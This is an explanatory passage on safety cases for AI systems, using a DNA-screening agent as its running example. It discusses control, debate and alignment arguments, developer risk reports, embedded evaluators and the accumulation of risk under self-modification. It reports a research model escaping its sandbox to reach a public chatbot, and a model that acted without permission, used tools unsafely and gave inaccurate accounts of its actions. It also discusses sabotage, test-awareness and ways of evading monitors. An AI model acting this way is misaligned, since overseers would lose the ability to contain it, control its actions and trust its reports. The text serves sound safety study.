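The proof about the release gate covers only the written definition of "dangerous", and the tests cover only orders like the ones the testers tried. A safety case can combine these partial results in one argument about the whole system.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes a common layout for safety cases. Each claim rests on evidence (an established fact, such as a test result) and an argument (the rule that connects the evidence to the claim). The developer splits a top claim about the whole system into sub-claims, and keeps splitting until some evidence bears directly on each one.

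A careful safety case also lists the known reasons for doubt, which engineers call "defeaters". One defeater for the screening agent is that the test orders may have been easier to recognise than real ones. The developer can run better tests, weaken the claim, or admit that the doubt remains.

### A safety case for the screening agent

Suppose the top claim is that the system will approve no dangerous order before the next annual review. The developer could break this claim down by the ways it might be false. The probabilities are illustrative.

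| Sub-claim | Evidence | Known reason for doubt | Chance that it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The release gate lets through no listed sequence | Computer-checked proof | Real servers may differ from the model in the proof | 0.01% |
| The agent refuses dangerous orders that the list omits | 300,000 clean tests, and experts' estimate of how many such orders arrive | Customers may use disguises that the testers didn't try | 0.1% |
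| Staff never wrongly override a refusal | Two signatures for every override | One customer may deceive both employees | 0.2% |
| The software in use is the version that the developer proved and tested | Hourly automatic comparison | An attacker may tamper with the comparison | 0.05% |
| There is no other route to a dangerous approval | A search by outside experts | They may have missed one | 0.5% |

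The figure for unlisted orders needs both tests and expert judgement. Based on the tests, the agent's error rate is at most about one in 100,000. If the experts expect 100 unlisted dangerous orders in the year, the chance that the agent approves at least one is at most about 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. As with the tests, hostile customers could make this figure far too low.

### How confidence passes up the argument

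The top claim is false if any one of the sub-claims is false. The chance of that is at most the sum of the separate chances:

$$0.01\% + 0.1\% + 0.2\% + 0.05\% + 0.5\% = 0.86\%$$

This limit holds however the failures are related. If they are independent, the exact figure is 0.858%, so assuming independence hardly changes the result. The weakest evidence matters much more, because more than half of the total comes from the experts' doubt about routes they may have missed. A perfect proof about the gate would lower the total only to 0.85%. The gate is still worth having, because without it the agent would have to catch every listed sequence by itself.

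Dependence becomes important when a harm occurs only if several safeguards all fail. Suppose an employee also reads every order, and the agent and the employee each miss 1% of disguised dangerous orders. Multiplying the two rates suggests that one in 10,000 gets past both. But the correct calculation is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{agent misses}) \times P(\text{employee misses} \mid \text{agent misses})$$

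If every disguise that fools the agent also fools the employee, the last term is 1 and one order in 100 gets through, a hundred times the first estimate. If only a tenth of the agent's misses come from such disguises, more than one in 1,000 still gets through.

A developer who multiplies the safeguards' failure probabilities therefore needs evidence that the safeguards fail for different reasons, and Butler and Finelli showed how hard it is to get this from testing. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. They also warn that a safety case is no substitute for a risk model, which traces the paths from a hazard to a harm and estimates how likely and how severe each one is. They want safety cases to draw on risk models. For the screening agent, a risk model would be the best way to reduce the doubt about whether some routes to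 harm have been missed.

### From nuclear plants to frontier AI

Britain did much to turn safety cases into a legal requirement. After the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the government introduced licences for nuclear plants, and operators had to justify in writing that their plants were safe. The Piper Alpha oil platform disaster killed 167 people in 1988 and led to a law requiring safety cases offshore. A similar law for railway operators followed in 1994, and the Ministry of Defence came to require safety cases for military aircraft. In each industry the operator has to argue that its system is safe, and the regulator decides whether to accept the argument.

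*A Structured Approach* points out that engineers in these industries design to a precise specification, can search systematically for hazards, and can usually leave a finished case alone until the design changes. AI developers, however, discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. They also often have no certified system to compare it with, so they may argue only that it is "no worse" than existing practice, which nobody has shown to be safe. If a company builds on another firm's model, the supplier may also update that model without notice. If the DNA companies rented their model, such an update could undermine their safety case.

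Clymer and colleagues gave an early general account of safety cases for advanced AI in 2024. They sort the main arguments into four groups:

- **Inability:** the AI system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control:** it might be able to, but the measures around it would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it would behave well even if it could cause a catastrophe.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the system to be safe.

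The inability argument is the easiest to support with tests, but it fails as models improve. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have written examples for different stages of that improvement. Goemans and colleagues (2024) wrote a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, considered an agent inside an AI company that might try to leak sensitive data. A team of testers plays a hostile agent and tries to get the data past the company's safeguards.

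The control argument depends on three claims: that the testers brought out the model's full ability to leak data, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that the developer extrapolates cautiously from the results. It doesn't require the model to have good aims, which is an advantage when nobody can check them. Its weak point is the testers' skill, because a model cleverer than the testers may find a way to leak data that they missed.

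Researchers are still some way from agreeing on how to write safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general models). In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call the debate "nascent" and set out to rethink its foundations.

### A safety case based on debate

Controls and tests become less convincing once a model is better at its work than the people checking it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent could sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results that no employee can spot.

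They propose training the agent with debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei described in 2018. One copy of the model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a human judge decides which wins. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. Suppose the argument has 1,024 steps and one is wrong. The attacker identifies the half that contains the mistake, then the half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, one step remains for the judge to check.

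Theorists have proved that honest answers win in idealised versions of this game if both sides play as well as possible and the judge is reliable on small steps. A judge with little time can then get correct answers to problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone. But real training doesn't produce perfect players, and a dishonest debater might build an argument whose flaw neither side can locate.

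The safety case therefore surrounds the theoretical result with other claims:

1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. It won't become much less honest while in use, because the developer keeps training it.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

The theorem supports only the second claim, and only to the extent that the real game resembles the idealised one. The first claim depends on training. A model improves by trying better strategies and being rewarded for them, so a model that deliberately avoided some strategies during training might never learn to be honest. Buhl and colleagues assume "exploration guarantees" that rule this out, but obtaining them is still a research problem.

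The fourth claim limits where the argument applies. A research agent might have to report many false results before it did serious harm, and continued training could correct it in the meantime. But a mostly honest screening agent could cause a disaster with one approval. Debate could help people find mistakes by such an agent, but this safety case would fail.

### What Anthropic asserts

Anthropic publishes the risk assessments that come closest to a full safety case for a developer's current models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that a model acting on its own could contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and rated it "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 gave almost the same rating for sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time.

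In the February report, Anthropic argues that earlier models and the incentives in training give little reason to expect a model with dangerous aims, and that its own investigation found none. It also argues that the model is not capable enough to have undermined that investigation. Some of the support for this comes from exercises in which researchers deliberately create flawed models and study them.

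Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 has a more explicit structure, with eight numbered claims about misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. One is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four sub-claims, but it rates the danger only "unlikely" in two of them and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two.

This reasoning can be sound, because the four sub-claims are separate reasons to doubt the same danger. Suppose experience with earlier models suggests a 10% chance of severe misalignment, or odds of 1 to 9, and an investigation then finds nothing. If the investigation would miss a badly misaligned model 20% of the time and would almost always clear a good one, the odds fall to 1 to 45, or about 2%. A clean result from a second check that misses half of badly misaligned models would lower the chance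 to about 1%.

But these calculations assume that the checks miss models for unrelated reasons. If both depend on the model not realising that it is in a test, a model that fools one will probably fool the other, and the second check adds almost nothing. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibilities that models recognise evaluations more often, or have stronger covert abilities, than it believes, and that abilities change suddenly with scale.

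Anthropic has since become less confident. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic was right to raise its estimate, but the incidents that exposed a weakness in its safety argument came from outside the argument.

These ratings are words, so it is hard to tell how far the estimate moved. One reader might take "low" to mean 1 in 100, while another might take it to mean 1 in 10,000. A regulator with a numerical limit couldn't tell whether either rating met it. Anthropic also judged in February that continuing to develop and release AI passes "a societal cost-benefit test". That conclusion depends on both the value and the risks of the company's work, and people outside the company might weigh the two differently.

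### What OpenAI asserts, and the model it held back

OpenAI published early guidelines on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any company continues a frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each level of ability brings new complexity.

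OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes its current process. A model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Alignment is least certain during training, so at that stage OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring and sandboxes (isolated computing environments). It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape the sandboxes. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, this is a control argument, with more weight on trustworthiness as the model gains access to the world.

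An incident on 20 September shows why each layer needs its own evidence. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a research model meant to be offline exploited a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. The isolation failed, but a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. A safety case that counted the monitor as a safeguard would also have to show that nothing terrible could happen before the run stopped.

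The same month, OpenAI decided not to release a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned in October. In tests the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and communicating its actions. The model had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk that the model would overstep its limits.

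The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's standard can stop a commercially valuable release. But the judgement was comparatively easy because the tests had found failures. A company learns much less when a model passes, and deciding how much confidence to place in a clean record is harder. OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod inquiry

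Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that asking engineers to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, because they look for evidence that supports that conclusion and pay less attention to evidence against it. She proposed that they instead try to show that the system is *unsafe*, as engineers traditionally do when they analyse hazards.

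In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry concluded in 2009 that the case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. BAE had left over 40% of the hazards "open" and over 30% "unclassified". Many people had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and Haddon-Cave blamed this assumption for turning the safety case into paperwork.

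AI companies could easily make the same mistake. They have commercial reasons to want their models judged safe, and their earlier models have not caused a catastrophe. Anthropic counts experience with earlier models as evidence. That is reasonable to a point, but the Nimrod's safety record also looked reassuring until a rare combination of faults occurred.

One remedy is to include the doubts in the safety case. A developer who has to write down why a claim might be false will find those reasons harder to ignore, although the developer still chooses which ones to include. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators also consider a "risk case", in which somebody argues that the system is dangerous. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" for a similar reason. The proposal from Clymer and colleagues comes close to what Leveson asked for, and it would work best if the team arguing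 against the developer had the same access to the evidence and a reason to win.

Independent review is the other common remedy. Outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro found that the company had left important terms undefined. But the Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, the defence firm QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had failed to do its job properly.

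Even a conscientious reviewer can examine only what the company provides. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August report using only Anthropic's internal version of it (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Reviewers working this way can find a bad inference or an overconfident rating, but they are much less likely to find a test result that the company left out.

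### What outsiders can check

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) asked early on how AI developers could make claims that others can verify. They call a claim verifiable if it is precise enough to be false and people can gather evidence about it. Their suggestions included outside audits, rewards for finding safety problems, shared records of incidents, and logs that let an auditor reconstruct how a developer built a system.

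Some kinds of evidence are easier to check than others. Anyone with a proof checker can recheck the release gate's proof on a laptop, without trusting the developer or the AI system that found it. They would still need to see the definition of "dangerous" and confirm that the companies run the program the proof covers. Outsiders can repeat a test if they have access to the model and the questions. But the companies can't publish 300,000 dangerous orders, because the collection would help anyone who wanted to cause harm. They would have to let a laboratory run the test in private, and everyone else would have to trust that laboratory.

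Internal evidence is the hardest to check because only the developer holds its training records, staff messages and unreleased models. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners whom banking regulators place inside large banks. The terms differ considerably.

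| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
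| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but cannot block a report | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* links Anthropic's 15 October announcement to researchers' concern that AI companies have too much influence over outside reviews. METR can now publicly dispute a redaction, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted material. It is the only evaluator with these terms. Infobae describes two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

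OpenAI named its four assessors a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's questions resemble the sub-claims of a safety case. It will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards, whether hard tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it.

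Critics replied that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two assessors seem able to talk to employees. She thinks talking to staff is valuable because they point out what an assessor has missed. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance.

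Under the terms that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip, but it also lets the company withhold confirmation of facts that an employee would mention only in private.

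Assessors need time as well as access. The three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's security incident at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, had six days on site in total. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that there was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the researchers themselves described this limitation in their report. OpenAI's principles for assessors ask for time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. That delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify when the finding is that a safety claim is false and people continue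 to rely on it.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be the most serious restriction. In its August report, Anthropic rates catastrophic harm as less likely from outside customers' use of its models than from use inside the company. If the same is true at OpenAI, the ban will keep the public from seeing results about the models that matter most. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce explains that an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the assessment. Transluce is taking no payment, and it will report publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

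## How small risks add up over the operational lifetime

An assessor who spends six weeks inside an AI company can judge the systems the company has at the time, but the DNA companies need their screening agent to be safe for ten years. The agent will make 3.65 billion decisions in that period, and a risk that is negligible on any single day can become a near-certainty over ten years.

### From one decision to 3.65 billion

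Suppose the agent has a chance $p$ of wrongly approving a dangerous order each time it makes a decision, and that the decisions are independent. It avoids this mistake once with probability $1-p$, twice in a row with probability $(1-p)^2$, and $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one failure in $n$ decisions is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in a billion, the chance of at least one wrong approval in 3.65 billion decisions is about 97%, and the companies should expect three or four of them. To keep the ten-year chance to 1%, $p$ can be no higher than about 2.7 in a trillion. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take more than a trillion tests without a failure.

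A wrong approval by the agent leads to catastrophe only if the customer turns the DNA into something harmful, releases it and causes an outbreak that nobody contains. If one wrong approval in a thousand ended this way, the chance of such an outbreak over the ten years would be about 0.4%.

The same arithmetic applies to a proof about the outside world, because its world model could be wrong at any step. Suppose a developer proves that a system is safe according to a world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the system should then be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000 per day, this lower bound is only 69% over ten years. The other 31% covers every case in which the model is wrong at some point, and the system might still do no harm in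 many of those cases.

### Failures with a common cause

An average failure rate is a poor guide to lifetime risk unless we also know whether the failures share a cause. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent has a flaw that makes it wrongly approve one order in ten million, and that without the flaw it never fails. The average rate is again one in a billion, but the chance of at least one wrong approval in ten years is now only 1%. If the agent has the flaw, it will probably approve about 365 dangerous orders in that time.

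The chance of at least one failure over the system's lifetime is at most $n \times p$, however the failures are related. A failure rate of 2.7 in a trillion per decision therefore keeps the ten-year risk below 1%, even if the causes are unknown. At a rate of one in a billion, the lifetime risk could be anywhere from one in a billion, if all the decisions succeed or fail together, to near-certainty.

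The companies will run many copies of the same model, and every copy has the same flaws. If the model always gives the same answer to the same order, sending an order to a thousand copies is no riskier than sending it to one. But if its answers vary at random, an order with a one in a thousand chance of approval has a 63% chance of being approved at least once in a thousand attempts, so the companies should limit how often a customer can resubmit.

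Identical copies also leave people less time to react. When one airliner has a fault, investigators can often ground the others before they fail too, but a customer who finds a disguise that fools one copy of the agent can use it against every copy at every company on the same day.

### Why the hazard rate has to fall

The hazard rate is the chance of a first failure in the next period, given that none has happened so far. If $h_t$ is the hazard rate in year $t$, the chance of getting through $n$ years without a failure is

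$$(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n)$$

A constant hazard rate of 1% a year leaves a 37% chance of surviving a century and almost no chance of surviving a thousand years. Even one constant source of risk, however small, eventually leads to failure. If the rate instead starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of never failing is about 98%. *Survival Strategies* (2008) argues that a subject can hope to survive indefinitely only if its yearly chance of survival keeps rising towards certainty.

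The hazard rate also has to fall fast enough to leave a chance of never failing. If it is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on, the yearly risks add up without limit, and failure is certain in the long run. But it would take nearly $10^{30}$ years for the chance of failure to reach even 50%. For a system with a ten-year life, the size of the risk over those ten years matters far more than whether it eventually vanishes. Even a constant risk of 1% a year leaves a 90% chance of operating for ten years without failure.

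Hazard rates can fall because engineers fix faults, and because a clean record is evidence that the system has no flaw. In the example with the 1% chance of a flaw, a flawed agent would make about three wrong approvals in its first month. If the month passes without one, the chance of a flaw drops from 1% to about 0.05%. This drop is justified only if someone would have noticed a wrong approval. Hazard rates can also rise, as when customers learn new disguises, staff grow complacent or a supplier updates the model.

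*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that AI agents succeed less often on longer tasks because they have a roughly constant hazard rate, meaning that their chance of failing in each minute of work stays about the same. Under this model, an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would complete 80% of 19-minute tasks, but would reach 99% only on tasks shorter than a minute. Most of these failures are ordinary mistakes that people can correct, so the failure rate doesn't measure the risk of catastrophe. A constant rate does suggest that an agent won't become more reliable simply by working longer without supervision.

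### Yudkowsky's argument about self-modification

An AI system that rewrites itself takes a risk with every rewrite. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this to argue that AI safety needs something like mathematical proof. He summarised the argument in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), a post introducing a draft paper with Marcello Herreshoff, and developed it in online discussions. It has six steps:

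1. An AI that improves itself may do so a very large number of times, perhaps a billion.
2. Some of these changes affect the code that represents or interprets its goals. A mistake there could be catastrophic, and the changed system may have no reason to undo it.
3. Suppose each such change has a "conditionally independent" chance of catastrophic failure, meaning a chance that remains even if every earlier change went well. At one in a million per change, a failure somewhere in a billion changes is practically certain. To keep the total to 1%, the chance per change would have to be about one in 100 billion.
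4. Statistical tests leave a chance of this kind at every change.
5. Proofs don't. A proof is as strong as its axioms, and if the axioms are true, the billionth theorem is as reliable as the first.
6. At least at first, the changes take place inside a computer chip, which is predictable enough for proofs to apply.

Yudkowsky concluded that something like mathematical reasoning may suit certain kinds of self-modification at some stages of an AI's development. He stressed that the aim was never perfect safety, which he called "some chimera of absolute safety-feeling". If there is a 5% chance that the axioms are false, the chance of disaster is a frightening 5%, but it is the same after a billion changes as after one.

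The third step is simple arithmetic, but other steps are open to doubt. Proof checkers can have flaws, as Lean's kernel did, and a system that submits a billion proofs has a billion chances to exploit one. In that case, the risk does grow with the number of changes.

Chips also make occasional random errors. Yudkowsky proposed proving that a program still works if any one instruction goes wrong, so that a failure would take at least two simultaneous errors. Suppose the chance of one error is one in 100 million for each change. The chance of two independent errors would be about one in $10^{16}$, which adds up to one in ten million over a billion changes.

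The second step fits today's AI systems least well. A neural network's goals, if it has any, are spread across its weights, so there is no separate piece of code to prove things about. One critic with a machine-learning background objected in 2013 that almost any learning is a kind of self-modification, and that AI systems do this all the time without proofs. Errors still must not accumulate, but these points make proof a less practical way to prevent that.

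### Can errors stay rare without proof?

Critics in the same discussions argued that small risks do not inevitably add up. One argued that a bug need not survive a billion changes, because the fourth or tenth version of a system might fix it. Others replied that a bug in the part of the system that decides what counts as a bug may hide itself or introduce more bugs. The critic accepted that the system might get worse and claimed only that Yudkowsky's case for near-certain failure was wrong.

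The formula should count only errors that nobody catches in time. Suppose each update to the screening agent has a one in 10,000 chance of a dangerous mistake, and independent reviewers catch 99% of such mistakes. The chance of an uncaught mistake is then one in a million per update. Over 120 monthly updates, the total chance is about 0.01%, which most regulators would probably accept. Over a billion updates, failure is still practically certain. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore much stronger for a system that constantly rewrites itself without outside checks than for a product that a company updates monthly.

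A second reply was that statistical methods can also reach tiny error rates. One critic gave the example of a proved bound of $10^{-100}$ on the chance that a failure exists. Yudkowsky asked how any test could show this for a general problem without trying $10^{100}$ cases. Even that many samples would help only if they came from exactly the same distribution as real use.

Such numbers are possible when the problem has the right structure. If a flawed candidate has an independent 50% chance of failing each trial, its chance of passing all 333 trials is below $10^{-100}$. Some tests for prime numbers work similarly, because mathematicians have proved that a number that isn't prime will probably fail each random trial. Yudkowsky agreed that such cases exist and said he would accept a tiny failure rate derived from statistics if the assumptions were true, but he doubted that they would be.

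The critic also pointed out that we can compare averages with extreme confidence using relatively few samples. About 1.2 million independent samples are enough to estimate an average score between 0 and 1 to within 0.01, with a chance of error below $10^{-100}$. That bound applies only to the average, and doesn't show that the probability of a rare disaster is as low as $10^{-100}$, or even one in a thousand.

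More recent research uses this strength of statistics to control accumulation directly. A Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test and divide a fixed budget of risk among all the tests. If the total budget is $\delta$, the $k$-th test can have an error rate of

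$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

With a budget of 5%, the tests get 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on, which never add up to more than 5%. The chance of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement is therefore at most 5%, even if the system keeps changing forever. The tests don't have to be independent, but each must be valid given everything that came before it.

The later tests are very strict, but the number of comparisons they require grows slowly. Suppose a change improves the average score by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the developer wants a 90% chance of approving it. By the paper's formula, about 2,400 comparisons are enough for the first test and about 13,400 for the billionth.

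This largely answers Yudkowsky's fourth step, but only for changes whose danger lowers the average score. A change that raises the average score and adds a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster would probably pass. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't limit catastrophic losses. They also assume that no change can affect the test, its data or the record of the remaining budget.

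In 2,000 simulated sequences of 40 proposed changes to a small numerical program, a system that adopted whatever looked good in a quick trial made at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of the runs. A system with the risk budget made none, but needed about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5% test on each change also prevented all such changes, with slightly fewer comparisons than the budget. The budget's results were no better here, so its advantage was the guarantee.

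A finite total risk leaves a positive chance of never accepting an unsafe change, as *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) also notes. But the paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a gate that just classifies changes as safe or unsafe will accept only a limited number of improvements if the total risk is finite.

Another critic suggested tracking a measure of the system's quality, $X$, which ranges from 0 to 1. Catastrophe means that $X$ reaches 0, after which it stays there. Suppose that the expected next value of $X$ is always at least its present value. If $X$ starts at 0.9, its expected value at any later time is at least 0.9. Since $X$ can't be more than 1, the chance that it is still above 0 is also at least 0.9. The system therefore has at least a 90% chance of never failing, even though it may take a risk at every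 step.

A participant who helped explain the idea thought it mostly restated the problem, because it doesn't tell a designer how to find such a measure or keep it from falling. The condition is also demanding, because the hazard rate has to shrink as the system improves. A system at 0.99 can take at most a 1% risk of catastrophe at its next step, and a system at 1 can't take any. The mathematics is still useful where someone can prove the condition holds. Bengio and colleagues used a closely related argument to show that the true theory will probably never lose most of its credibility.

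### Why an agent cannot simply trust its successor

An AI system that approves its own changes by proof runs into the Löbian obstacle, which comes from a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose an agent reasons in a theory $T$ and wants to build a successor that acts only after proving in $T$ that the action is safe. To approve the successor in advance, the agent has to prove that any action $T$ proves safe really is safe, including actions nobody has thought of yet.

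Löb's theorem is that if $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true", then $T$ already proves $\varphi$. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can therefore trust itself about a statement only if it can prove the statement anyway. The agent would have to prove in advance that each of the successor's future actions is safe, which defeats much of the point of building a successor that can think for itself.

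The agent could give the successor a weaker theory, which $T$ can prove reliable, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics that avoid the obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found partial solutions, but they left open how agents that reason with probabilities should decide whether to modify themselves. Any realistic AI system would have to reason this way. *Seeking Collaborators* describes self-trust as the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modifications.

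The DNA companies can avoid the problem by keeping one proof checker and requiring each new version of the release gate to come with a proof that it never releases a dangerous order. No version then has to rely on the reasoning of the next. Yudkowsky's supporters called this kind of rule their starting point, because the difficulty appears only when the system also has to replace the checker or the theory behind it. A company that screens DNA has little reason to allow such replacements, but a system meant to redesign every part of itself could not avoid the problem so easily.

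### Keeping a claim valid in service

Every new version of the screening agent needs its own verification, and the risks of the versions add up. Clymer and colleagues gave 0.1% per deployment window as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. If each window lasts a month and the risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe over ten years is about 11%. A regulator who wants to limit the ten-year risk to 1% can allow only about 0.008% per month. Otherwise a company could pass every review and still have a high risk of catastrophe over the decade.

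Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless someone has verified it again. If a review is late, the system stops, so the delay costs money but does not reduce safety. A shorter period also makes verification easier because the proof covers less time. They expect repeated verification to become cheaper once good specifications and tools exist, whereas a company has to pay for thorough testing again with each new system.

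A system's surroundings can change even if the system doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who get used to self-driving cars and drive more aggressively around them, so a car's record of a million safe miles may no longer apply. They think developers should assume such shifts will happen, since powerful AI is likely to create new situations.

A company can monitor whether its assumptions still hold. The safety case for the screening agent assumed about 100 unlisted dangerous orders a year. If the agent refuses 40 in January, that assumption is probably wrong, even if the agent has made no mistakes. The company could also look for orders unlike any in the test collection. Monitoring would be less useful against dangerous orders disguised as ordinary ones, since nothing would seem to have changed.

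For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues want the backup system to take over before an assumption fails, and to meet only a smaller set of core safety requirements. The screening companies can hold orders until a person reviews them, but the alarm has to come before the parcel leaves, because nobody can reliably recall shipped DNA. The companies could hold every approved order for a day to leave time for an alarm. They also have to limit false alarms, because at one per 10,000 orders, staff would get 100 a day and might start to dismiss them without looking.

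If an AI system helps to update itself, its tests can drift as well. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) describes how a program that writes test questions could silently drop the hard ones, or an automatic evaluator could start to reward answers that merely agree with each other. The system's scores would then improve while its real ability shrank. The paper recommends keeping audit records, permissions, rollback (the ability to restore an earlier version) and independent evaluation separate from the parts that the system can normally change. It also recommends stating, for each update, what changed and what observation would show that it hadn't helped.

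A change to the process that produces the updates is more serious, because it may affect every later version. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore concludes that developers must recheck earlier guarantees after such a change. How well any guarantee lasts through a long series of updates remains an open question.

The standards of verification differ in which changes make a claim lapse.

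| Standard | Changes that end the claim | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A change to the verified program, a fault in the proof checker, or hardware or supporting software that behaves differently from the model | Correct the model or the checker and prove the theorem again |
| Sound probability bound | A change to the system, an event that the world model excludes, or a shift in the assumed probabilities | Revise the world model and calculate the bound again |
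| Statistical evidence | A new version of the system, or orders in use that no longer resemble the tests | Collect new tests and start the count again |
| Safety case | A change that undermines any supporting claim, a new route to harm, or the end of the agreed period | Revise the affected claims and submit the case for review |

The proof about the release gate still holds if the AI agent is replaced entirely, but the agent's 300,000 clean tests may no longer apply after even a small update.

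## How small the chance of an irreversible catastrophe must be

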